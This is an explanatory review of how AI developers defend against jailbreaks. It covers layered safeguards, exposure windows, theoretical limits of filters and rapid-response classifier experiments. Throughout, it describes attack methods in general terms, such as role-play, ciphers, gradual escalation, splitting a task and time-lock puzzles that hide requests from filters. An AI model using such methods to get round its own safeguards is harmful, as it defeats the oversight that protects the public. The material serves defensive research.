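# Reactive and Proactive Defences Against Jailbreaks of AI Models

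## What a jailbreak is and when a defence can act

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past an AI model's safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help: training, filters, monitoring or limits on access. Developers' strictest safeguards concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with serious cyberattacks.

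Developers build or change reactive defences in response to attacks they have observed, and build proactive defences to stop attacks that nobody has yet observed. Reactive work has a known target but starts late, while proactive work can be in place on the first day but requires developers to guess what will come. How well either works depends a good deal on where the defence sits in the system, because developers can change some safeguards in hours and others only in months.

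### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. This gives it broad abilities but no settled tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in a later stage, called post-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has described the usual methods. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals. They also ask people which of several answers is better, turn those preferences into a reward, and train the model to earn more of it. In newer variants, an AI system supplies much of this feedback by following written principles.

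According to the Forum, safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities intact. A jailbreak therefore only has to put the request in a form that the learned refusal does not cover.

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, sorts hand-written jailbreaks by why they work. Some exploit competing objectives, setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, often through role-play. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, which arises because the model's general training covered many more kinds of text than its safety training. A request in a rare language, for example, may be intelligible to the model but unlike anything it was trained to refuse. Attackers can also use one model to write and refine jailbreaks for another automatically, or approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation.

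### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that defeats the safeguard, and a payload, the harmful question. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few payloads, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, so the attacker can keep the exploit and swap the payload. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, because an exploit that cannot be reused takes more work per question and people have little reason to share it.

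Developers care a great deal about how broadly a jailbreak works, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assumes that a would-be weapon maker without expert training needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, the most worrying jailbreak is one that works across the whole domain and leaves the model's answers detailed and correct, though both properties come in degrees. When Anthropic introduced the protections described in the report, it said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks. That choice depends on the assumption being right, and Anthropic concedes that somebody might get a useful plan from a short exchange and carry it out without further help.

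For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a grade below the narrow harmful jailbreak, the minor jailbreak. This kind gets past the filters only for requests that are probably harmless and that the filters block out of caution. A report that someone has "jailbroken" a model could therefore describe a bypass that is probably harmless or one that gives anyone who knows the technique a whole class of dangerous help.

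Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and points out that the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the model's user. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the developer can ban them. Banning the user doesn't help against injection, because the user has done nothing wrong. The techniques overlap, and a hidden instruction may itself contain a jailbreak.

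### The layers of defence

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI describes its system as trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection and the disruption of abusers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, adds an earlier step, which is filtering dangerous material out of the text the model first learns from.

**The model's training** is the slowest layer to change. A developer who finds a gap in the data filtering can close it properly only by training a model from scratch. Post-training is less drastic because it starts from an existing model. Even so, Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model is expensive and slow, so the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

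Size is part of the reason, but the same network also produces every answer the model gives. An adjustment meant to stop one jailbreak can therefore change replies to unrelated questions. The Frontier Model Forum warns in particular of over-refusal, where a patched model starts to decline ordinary medical questions. The developer has to check the whole model again before releasing it, so large gains in this layer can arrive with a new model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

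**Classifiers** are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. A classifier has one job, so a developer can replace it without touching the main model, and can test the replacement on that one job. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds:

- A developer can simply instruct a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful. This is easy to set up and to revise, but it adds cost and delay to every request.
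- A developer can train a language model specially for the task. That takes longer to build and usually runs more cheaply.
- A probe is a much simpler classifier that reads the main model's internal activity while it composes an answer. Probes cost very little to run and are quick to retrain, though a developer generally has to retrain them for each new version of the main model.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its staff could make a new classifier from reported jailbreaks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. Most classifiers produce a score, so a developer can respond even faster, without retraining, by lowering the score at which blocking begins.

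Detectors need frequent updates because the inputs they receive change over time and stop resembling their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Using real jailbreaks from 2023, Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained once and never updated missed more attacks as the months passed. Classifiers can also be attacked themselves. NIST cautions that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard, in which case the second layer adds less protection than it appears to.

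**Monitoring after the fact** means searching records of past conversations for signs of abuse. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use larger and slower models than a live filter allows, and can look for patterns across many exchanges. Human reviewers can check doubtful cases, but they can't keep up with large volumes. Developers can revise the monitoring fairly freely, because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't block a user's answer. Since the harmful answer has already gone out, monitoring protects mainly against the next use of the same jailbreak.

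**Action against accounts** covers bans, identity checks and different treatment for different users. A developer can close an account in moments without understanding how the jailbreak worked. But the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and an attacker may open another account or spread a task over several. OpenAI applies more cautious treatment to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models without the live classifiers, so it must watch for theft of those customers' credentials.

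### What the defender knew

Whether a defence is reactive or proactive depends on what the defender knew while building it, so the same technique can be either. Adversarial training, for example, means training a model or classifier on attacks so that it resists them. It is reactive when the developer trains on known jailbreaks to stop those same jailbreaks, and proactive when the developer invents a broad range of attacks in the hope of covering ones that nobody has tried.

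A single update can react to the attack that prompted it and also give some proactive protection against others. Anthropic found that training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against quite different ones, so it expected its system to grow stronger with each such update. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection an update gives against other attacks.

Red-teaming further blurs the distinction between reactive and proactive defences. It means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with the owner's consent or for research. When OpenAI extended the safeguards of GPT-5.6 to cover universal jailbreaks, it was reacting to observed attacks, although its own automated red-teaming had found them. Red-teaming before release lets a developer do some of its reactive work before any criminal has access to the model.

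Most real systems combine proactive and reactive defences. Anthropic prepared its Constitutional Classifiers in advance, training them on artificial examples generated from written rules, but planned from the start to keep updating them. Claude Fable 5 was released with classifiers in place, and Anthropic trained another after outside researchers reported a way past them. Some updates have purposes other than responding to attacks. For example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block many fewer harmless requests.

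### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when an attack first works until a fix is in use. It consists of the time needed to notice the attack, build a fix and deploy it.

The time a developer takes to notice a jailbreak is the hardest part of its response to measure. Developers learn of jailbreaks from their own monitoring, red-teaming, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and hired firms that watch public forums and black markets. All of these work best on jailbreaks that circulate. If an attacker finds one and keeps quiet, the developer may never learn when it was found.

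The time needed to build a fix depends on the weakness. Anthropic's figure of 30 to 40 minutes applies when more training examples will solve the problem. When an attack reveals a fundamental flaw, Anthropic allows weeks to months for new defensive techniques or a redesign. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity lists the lack of any near-term fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's rating.

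Deploying a defence can easily take longer than building it. Anthropic says it can often complete a quick repair in 1 to 10 days, of which training takes less than an hour. Halving the training time would save about 20 minutes. A company that wants a shorter window would gain more by improving how it discovers attacks and releases software.

The length of the window is only half of what determines how exposed a system is. The other half is how often a new window opens. If windows do not overlap, then

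share of time exposed = average length of a window ÷ average time between new jailbreaks

In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10. If each jailbreak stays available for one day, a new one can appear every 5 to 10 days, but if each lasts ten days, a new one can appear only every 50 to 100 days. Reactive defence shortens the time each jailbreak is available, and proactive defence makes new ones rarer. Anthropic's figure was an expectation, and it excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep private.

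### Measuring success and error

Three rates appear in nearly all the evidence. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden help. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a safeguard misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

An attack that a classifier misses can still fail, because the model itself may refuse it. If a classifier misses 5 attacks in 100 and the model refuses 3 of those 5, the classifier's false negative rate is 5%, but the attack success rate against the whole system is 2%. A low success rate may still be poor protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Limits on accounts help by reducing the number of attempts.

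A classifier with a low false positive rate can still block many harmless requests. Out of a million harmless requests, it would wrongly block 1,000 at a rate of 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. If the traffic also included 100 attacks and the classifier caught 95 of them at the 0.1% setting, it would block 1,095 requests in total, fewer than one in eleven of them attacks. If each request came from a different account and the developer banned every account that had a request blocked, it would ban more than ten innocent users for each attacker.

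Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. A classifier that blocks at the slightest suspicion will miss few harmful requests but annoy many people by blocking harmless ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5, blocking a wide range of requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. A false negative rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, and Piet and colleagues compare their detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

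The attacker matters just as much. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to get past a particular defence. Piet and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it, which suits a study of jailbreaks that people copy from public websites. The same detector could have a much higher false negative rate against an attacker who studies it first.

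## Theoretical arguments about who has the advantage

A developer has to release a safeguard before anyone can attack it. The attacker can then send requests, see which ones fail and adjust them, while the safeguard stays the same until its next update. Theorists have tried to work out how much going second helps the attacker, and whether any defence could remove that advantage.

### The order of play

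Game theorists call a contest of this kind a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game. The leader knows that the follower will see the leader's choice and respond to it, so the leader should pick the option whose best response does the least damage. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies this to single conversations, where the defender accepts, refuses or redirects each request in the expectation that the user will adapt to the reply. The same reasoning applies to a whole system of safeguards. The developer's problem is then

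min over d in D of [ max over a in A of S(d, a) ], subject to F(d) ≤ c

Here d is a defence, and D is the set of defences the developer could build. An attack is a, and A is the set of attacks that somebody could find and carry out. S(d, a) is the success rate of a against d. F(d) is the defence's false positive rate, and c is the highest such rate the developer will accept. For each defence that meets this limit, we find the attack with the highest success rate, then choose the defence for which that rate is lowest. Without the limit on F(d), the developer could trivially achieve perfect security by blocking everything.

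Suppose a developer can install only one of two filters, one that stops role-play attacks or one that stops requests in rare languages, and an attacker can use either method. Because the developer chooses first, the attacker uses the method that isn't blocked and succeeds every time. If the attacker had to choose first, the developer would install the matching filter and the attack would fail. Moving second is never a disadvantage in such a game, and *The Attacker Moves Second*, a set of tests described in a later section, takes its title from this point.

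Training against a fixed collection of attacks solves an easier problem, because it replaces the full set of attacks, A, with a finite list. Attacks outside the list may be worse than any on it, so a defence's good score on the list doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve. For example, a filter that had memorised the wording of a thousand known jailbreaks would score perfectly on those jailbreaks but might not stop any others.

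Researchers on image classifiers restricted attacks to tiny changes in an image's pixels, searched for the most damaging change and trained the classifier on it, repeating the search as the classifier improved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why this method transfers badly to language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so the search has no exact quantity to maximise. Text is made of discrete units that can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, and researchers set no limits on which prompts count as attacks. When the paper was written, people were still finding more damaging attacks than automated methods did. Even for images, where the goal is exact and the attacks are bounded, the problem remained largely unsolved after a decade.

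Rando and colleagues also discuss a more hopeful view, that a ban without exceptions may be simpler to enforce. An image classifier must still recognise cats, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce.

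The min-max problem doesn't by itself imply that the attacker wins. If some useful defence kept S(d, a) low for every attack, the developer would lose nothing by moving first. Several groups have tried to prove that no such defence exists, but their proofs depend heavily on their assumptions about the defence and the attacker.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

The best-known result about the model itself comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

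P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability distribution of the model's text before anyone prompts it, P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved source, and α is the weight of P₋. Safety training makes α very small but, by assumption, never zero.

A prompt then acts as evidence about which source is at work. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two sources apart. The odds start near α, so they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The exact theorem gives a prompt length of

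(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

A prompt of this length brings the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, to within ε of the level assumed for the bad source.

Because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of a behaviour's rarity, training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for behaviours they studied in Meta's Llama models, so the gain is between about a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. Other precautions do somewhat better. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also push it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker needs more text.

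Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its text to prompt the chat model. The chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. In a model without safety training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

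However, disagreeableness is only a manner of responding, while answering a hard technical question correctly also requires knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply if the model can't produce the behaviour at all, which developers hope to ensure by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

On a real service, limiting the number of queries would do little against this attack, because one prompt is enough once somebody has it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but users paste in whole documents, and a limit of three sentences would make the product unusable for them. A classifier is more promising. The theorem assumes that prompts reach the model unfiltered, and its proof builds the prompt from text typical of bad behaviour, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

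### Judging text by its meaning

Classifiers have theoretical limits of their own. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge a text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls in a forbidden class. No filter can therefore always tell malicious code from harmless code. They concede that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, although detecting malware is also hard in practice.

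Their argument about encoded answers applies to texts of limited length. Suppose the model can write its answer in any code, and the user may know how to decode it while the filter does not. A forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, because the user can recover it. Any innocent-looking text could be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that sees only the answer must allow everything or block everything.

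A user normally has to tell the model which code to use. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together therefore has information that the theorem assumes it lacks, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter. The developer can also block answers that look encoded, but this means refusing some harmless puzzles and programming tasks.

Filters do much better when they don't have to judge meaning. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each answer for a short list of known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. This method works for secrets that a developer can list, such as passwords, but nobody can list every way of explaining how to make a weapon. Even for passwords, 15,000 failed attacks don't prove that the filter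 is secure, because of the argument about encoding.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks in which the user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, requests each part in a separate conversation, and assembles the answers. The filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail, because no single answer is forbidden. In the most extreme version, a service allows only two answers, and the user recovers a forbidden text one binary digit at a time.

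Query limits would greatly slow that extreme version. A text of 5,000 characters, at eight digits each and with one query per digit, would take 40,000 queries, or 400 days at 100 queries a day. More natural ways of splitting a task need far fewer queries, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user must know how the parts fit together, which a novice may not. Monitoring can also link the requests, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, and should not expect a better classifier to solve it.

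### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A live filter has to be fast and cheap to run, so it usually has much less computing power than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker can exploit this gap with time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long sequence of calculations that extra computers can't shorten. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The filter, unlike the model, doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A useful filter must let innocent prompts through, so it lets this one through too.

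The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also uses a model built to find hidden puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside. The theorem therefore shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter, but not whether any particular commercial model is one of them.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model may look contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed to be only of academic interest. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a more practical case. Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and his colleagues disguised requests in a simple way that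 several commercial models could decode but their filters could not. This is good evidence that the gap between models and their filters matters in practice. The article's title still goes further than the theorem, since a stronger filter could decode that particular disguise.

A real service also has defences outside the theorem's assumptions. Ball and colleagues consider filters with no access to the model's internal computations, which probes can use. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out secure probes, though it doesn't show that probes are secure either. Monitoring after the fact can spend as long on a suspicious prompt as the model did, and the developer can then close the account. A hidden request might therefore get one answer but still be an unreliable method for a project that takes months.

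Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result requires a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this is necessary because a measure anyone could compute would itself be a filter. The result therefore applies to answers whose harm nobody can recognise by reading them, such as a business plan with a subtle discriminatory effect, and much less to plain instructions for making a known poison.

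### Claims about every guardrail

Other proofs seem to apply more broadly. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. It proves that if such a defence is continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites) and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, the defence can't make every result safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is in one piece, so safe prompts come arbitrarily close to the boundary with unsafe ones. A continuous rewrite that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must then also leave some boundary prompts unchanged, and those are not strictly safe.

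Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, so the logic is sound. But they say it doesn't cover safety training, filters on answers, human review, or classifiers that simply reject a prompt. These are most of the safeguards developers use. A classifier that blocks prompts is discontinuous by design, since a tiny change in its score can turn an answer into a refusal.

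In June 2026 NIST announced the most sweeping claim, that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any system for checking proofs will fail to confirm some true statements. The statement his proof uses is that no program shorter than a certain length can output a given prompt, which is a claim about the prompt's complexity. But a filter has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, and it may do that well without knowing how complex the prompt is. Getting from unprovable statements to successful jailbreaks therefore requires a further argument, which the proof doesn't include.

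Vassilev recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails to cover them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems, since he observes that even a finite context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, allows far more prompts than anyone could test. He also notes that his own theorems give attackers no method for finding a jailbreak.

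### Raising the attacker's cost

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that security does not require making successful attacks impossible. A safe is good enough if breaking into it costs a burglar more than the contents are worth. According to NIST, Vassilev likewise aims for a state in which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can spend. In the min-max problem, this standard shrinks A from all attacks that exist to those that somebody can afford to find.

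Banning attackers can give the defender an advantage when users are identifiable. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the developer detects half of all failed attempts and bans the account immediately. An attacker then has about a 2% chance of succeeding with each account before it is banned, and needs about 50 accounts on average. That is a minor obstacle if accounts are free, but it may be enough to stop the attacker if each account requires a verified identity. The calculation doesn't hold if the attacker can practise on a similar system that doesn't ban anyone.

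*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base an entire safety argument on the time and money a jailbreak requires. In its hypothetical example, red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. Whenever the real service would have banned them, the developer adds the time a person would need to get round the ban. It then compares the total with how long a novice would be willing to persist. The paper defines a novice as somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

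*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's classifiers of that name, contains a related model in which imperfect safeguards greatly reduce the chance that a long project succeeds. If a project needs 20 pieces of forbidden help and each has an independent 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 20 succeed about once in a million tries. The paper presents this model only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. That assumption fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because whatever gets the first answer will probably get the other 19.

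The argument from cost as a whole has the same problem. Only the first attacker has to spend time and money finding a jailbreak, and everyone else can copy it. A high cost of discovery therefore protects the public only if few people are both able and willing to bear it, and if the finder doesn't publish the result. Rando and colleagues add that progress in the average case can hide a lack of progress in the worst case. Newer models may well resist most attacks better and still fail against the best ones, and a rare failure matters more as models become more capable. The argument from cost is still the right way to frame the problem, but it makes the security of a service an empirical question, so a separate section covers measurements of the time and money an attack takes.

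### Jailbreak fixes and software patches

Computer security already has a routine for reactive defence. Somebody reports a flaw, the developer releases a patch, and users install it. A jailbreak fix looks similar, and in one way it is easier. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, a fix reaches every user at once, whereas old software can go unpatched for years. (A developer who has published a model's weights, so that people can run their own copies, loses this advantage.)

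Checking that a fix works is much harder for a jailbreak than for a typical software flaw, which has a specific location in the code. If a program accepts a longer input than its memory can hold, an engineer can find the line responsible, add a length check and confirm that the program now rejects every input above the limit, including those nobody has tried. A jailbreak has no single line to correct, so the developer retrains a model or classifier on examples and hopes that it has learned the general pattern. But the attacker can reword the request, and nobody can list every possible rewording. The test results are also uncertain, because another fallible model often judges whether an answer was harmful.

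Feng and Stiller (2026) formalise this asymmetry in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They study models that reveal protected content and assume that a program can recognise a forbidden answer. Anyone can quickly verify that a given prompt works by running it. Certifying that no prompt up to a given length works is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Designing a defence is harder still, because the developer needs a change that blocks forbidden answers for every prompt and keeps listed harmless answers intact. This is a yes-or-no version of the min-max problem.

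These are worst-case results for models in general, and Feng and Stiller identify some simple designs that a developer could certify quickly. Proving properties of ordinary software is also very hard in general, as Rice's theorem shows. In practice, software differs from models because many of its flaws have a narrow cause that an engineer can isolate and fix without solving the general problem.

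Developers therefore rely on testing, which can miss a lot. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts against each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who tried only 256 random prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those cases. Real prompt spaces are vastly larger. If one rewording in 10,000 still defeats a fix, 1,000 random tests will fail to find one about 90% of the time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may find one much sooner.

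Outsiders have even less information. Rando and colleagues complain that companies often change their models without announcing it. When an old jailbreak stops working, a researcher can't easily tell whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one wording.

### A simple model of exposure

If developers can't prevent every jailbreak or be sure that a fix is complete, the relevant measure is how often a working jailbreak exists. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

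Suppose new working attacks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and each stays open for an average of R months before a fix is in use. The number open at once then averages λR, and at least one is open for a share of the time equal to

1 − e^(−λR)

With two new attacks a month and a three-day response, R is 0.1 months and λR is 0.2, so at least one attack is open about 18% of the time. With a 30-day response, λR is 2 and the share rises to about 86%. When λR is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as the simpler ratio given earlier for exposure windows, but unlike the ratio, it remains correct when windows overlap.

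| New attacks | 3-day response | 10-day response | 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per month | 18% | 49% | 86% |
| 1 per month | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| 1 every 5 months | 2% | 6% | 18% |

Proactive work lowers λ and reactive work lowers R. Only their product matters here, so a developer who makes attacks ten times rarer gains as much as one who responds ten times faster, as the two 18% cells in the table show. Anthropic expects exposure on no more than one day in 5 to 10, which corresponds to a λR of between 0.11 and 0.22. With two new attacks a month, meeting that expectation would require an average response time of about 1.6 to 3.3 days.

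Improvements can also be hard to see at first. If λR, the average number of open jailbreaks, is 6, the developer is exposed 99.8% of the time. Halving λR reduces that only to 95%, so an attacker who needs just one working jailbreak would barely notice the improvement.

The model assumes that fixing one attack has no effect on the arrival of others, but a fix may prompt attackers to look for a way round it. If half of all fixes immediately lead to one new attack, each original attack starts a chain that lasts twice as long on average, and the 18% in the first example becomes 33%. If every fix leads to a new attack, the number of open attacks keeps growing and never reaches a steady level. A broad fix can also stop attacks that nobody has found yet, in which case reactive work lowers λ as well as R.

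A short typical response time can also hide long exposure to a few attacks. Suppose a developer closes nine attacks in ten within three days, but the tenth stays open for 300 days because nobody notices it or knows how to stop it. The typical response still takes three days, but the average is almost 33, and with two new attacks a month the system is exposed about 89% of the time. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours, but only against attacks it has already identified. They separately allow a month for noticing and correcting a rise in risk, and they call that figure an arbitrary placeholder.

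Finally, the formula counts narrow and universal jailbreaks equally and does not distinguish many short windows from a few long ones. An attacker who needs weeks of help could do much more with a 30-day window than with a three-day one, even if the 30-day windows occur a tenth as often and total exposure is the same 18%.

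## Experiments with defences that learn from a few observed attacks

Reactive defence depends on generalisation: after seeing an example or two of a jailbreak, the developer has to block the rest of its kind.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed building a whole defence around this requirement. They doubted that any fixed defence would hold, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They suggested monitoring for new jailbreaks, accepting that the first few would succeed, and updating the system quickly enough to limit the damage.

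### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

The method has four steps:

1. The developer identifies a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slow check, such as a large classifier or a human reviewer, can recognise the harmful answer after the user has received it.
2. A language model reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request.
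3. The model repeats this for many other requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
4. The developer mixes the original jailbreak and its variants with harmless requests, and uses the mixture to update the defence.

The variants help because a single example is ambiguous. If the one observed jailbreak uses role-play to ask about explosives, a classifier could learn to block role-play, that exact wording or any question about explosives. With a thousand prompts that use the same role-play to ask about other things, the classifier can much more easily pick out the role-play they share.

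To test the method, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, with six jailbreak strategies. In one, an attacking model keeps rewording a request until it works. In the others, the attacker hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, persuades the model to adopt looser rules, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, approaches the subject gradually over a conversation, or writes the request in a cipher. Each strategy also has an altered version, such as a different cipher or kind of task, that isn't used to update the defence. These versions simulate an attacker modifying a known jailbreak after a fix.

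The benchmark covers three chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open ones. Each is behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that reads requests. The training attacks, the familiar test attacks and the altered attacks each used a different set of 100 harmful requests. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### Five ways to use the variants

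Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which learned from the same variants:

| Defence | What the update does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts | Very good on familiar attacks after one example, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Llama Guard trains further on attacks and harmless requests | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
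| Classifier on embeddings | A simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless requests, using lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent each text's meaning | Slower to improve, and weaker on altered attacks |
| Classifier shown past attacks | Llama Guard sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new request | Slower to improve, but lost less on altered attacks |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a reminder, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on familiar ones, but gained little from more variants |

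After one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones, averaged over the models. These are relative reductions, so if half of all attempts had succeeded before the update, about one in 500 familiar attacks and one in 31 altered attacks would succeed after it. The text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but attackers can easily evade them by changing the wording.

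The altered attacks were still versions of the same six strategies, and the classifier had seen an example of each. The experiment therefore shows that an update can generalise well within a family of jailbreaks. It didn't include a strategy the classifier hadn't seen, so it doesn't show whether, for example, learning about ciphers helps against role-play.

All five defences refused more harmless requests after the update, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned classifier had the smallest increase, partly because the researchers reset its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level. They also note that Llama Guard had probably never trained on WildChat. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what WildChat requests look like, and a developer whose users make different kinds of requests might see more harmless ones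 refused.

WildChat also contains mostly ordinary requests, which rarely look like jailbreaks. A classifier trained on these variants would be most likely to wrongly block harmless requests that do look like jailbreaks, such as a story told through role-play or a puzzle in a cipher. Some of the variants had lost their harmful content. One was meant to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. Training a classifier to block such a prompt teaches it to block a style of request, whatever the request is for.

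Using more variants made the defences much more effective. In the comparison without variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks to fill the training set, and the fine-tuned classifier let through about 12% of attacks, counting familiar and altered ones together. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Attack success rates against the text patterns and the embedding classifier roughly halved.

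The quality of the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried variant-writing models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest reduced attack success against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, although not every increase in capability helped, and the other defences hardly benefited. Developers can therefore use a cheap model to write most of the training set.

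### Looking up examples instead of retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, object that frequent retraining is expensive, may make a model forget what it learned earlier, and may have to be done separately for every model a developer runs. This objection applies less to Peng and colleagues' best method than to retraining chat models, because that method retrains only the classifier, and one classifier can guard several chat models. Still, a defence that needs no retraining could be in use sooner.

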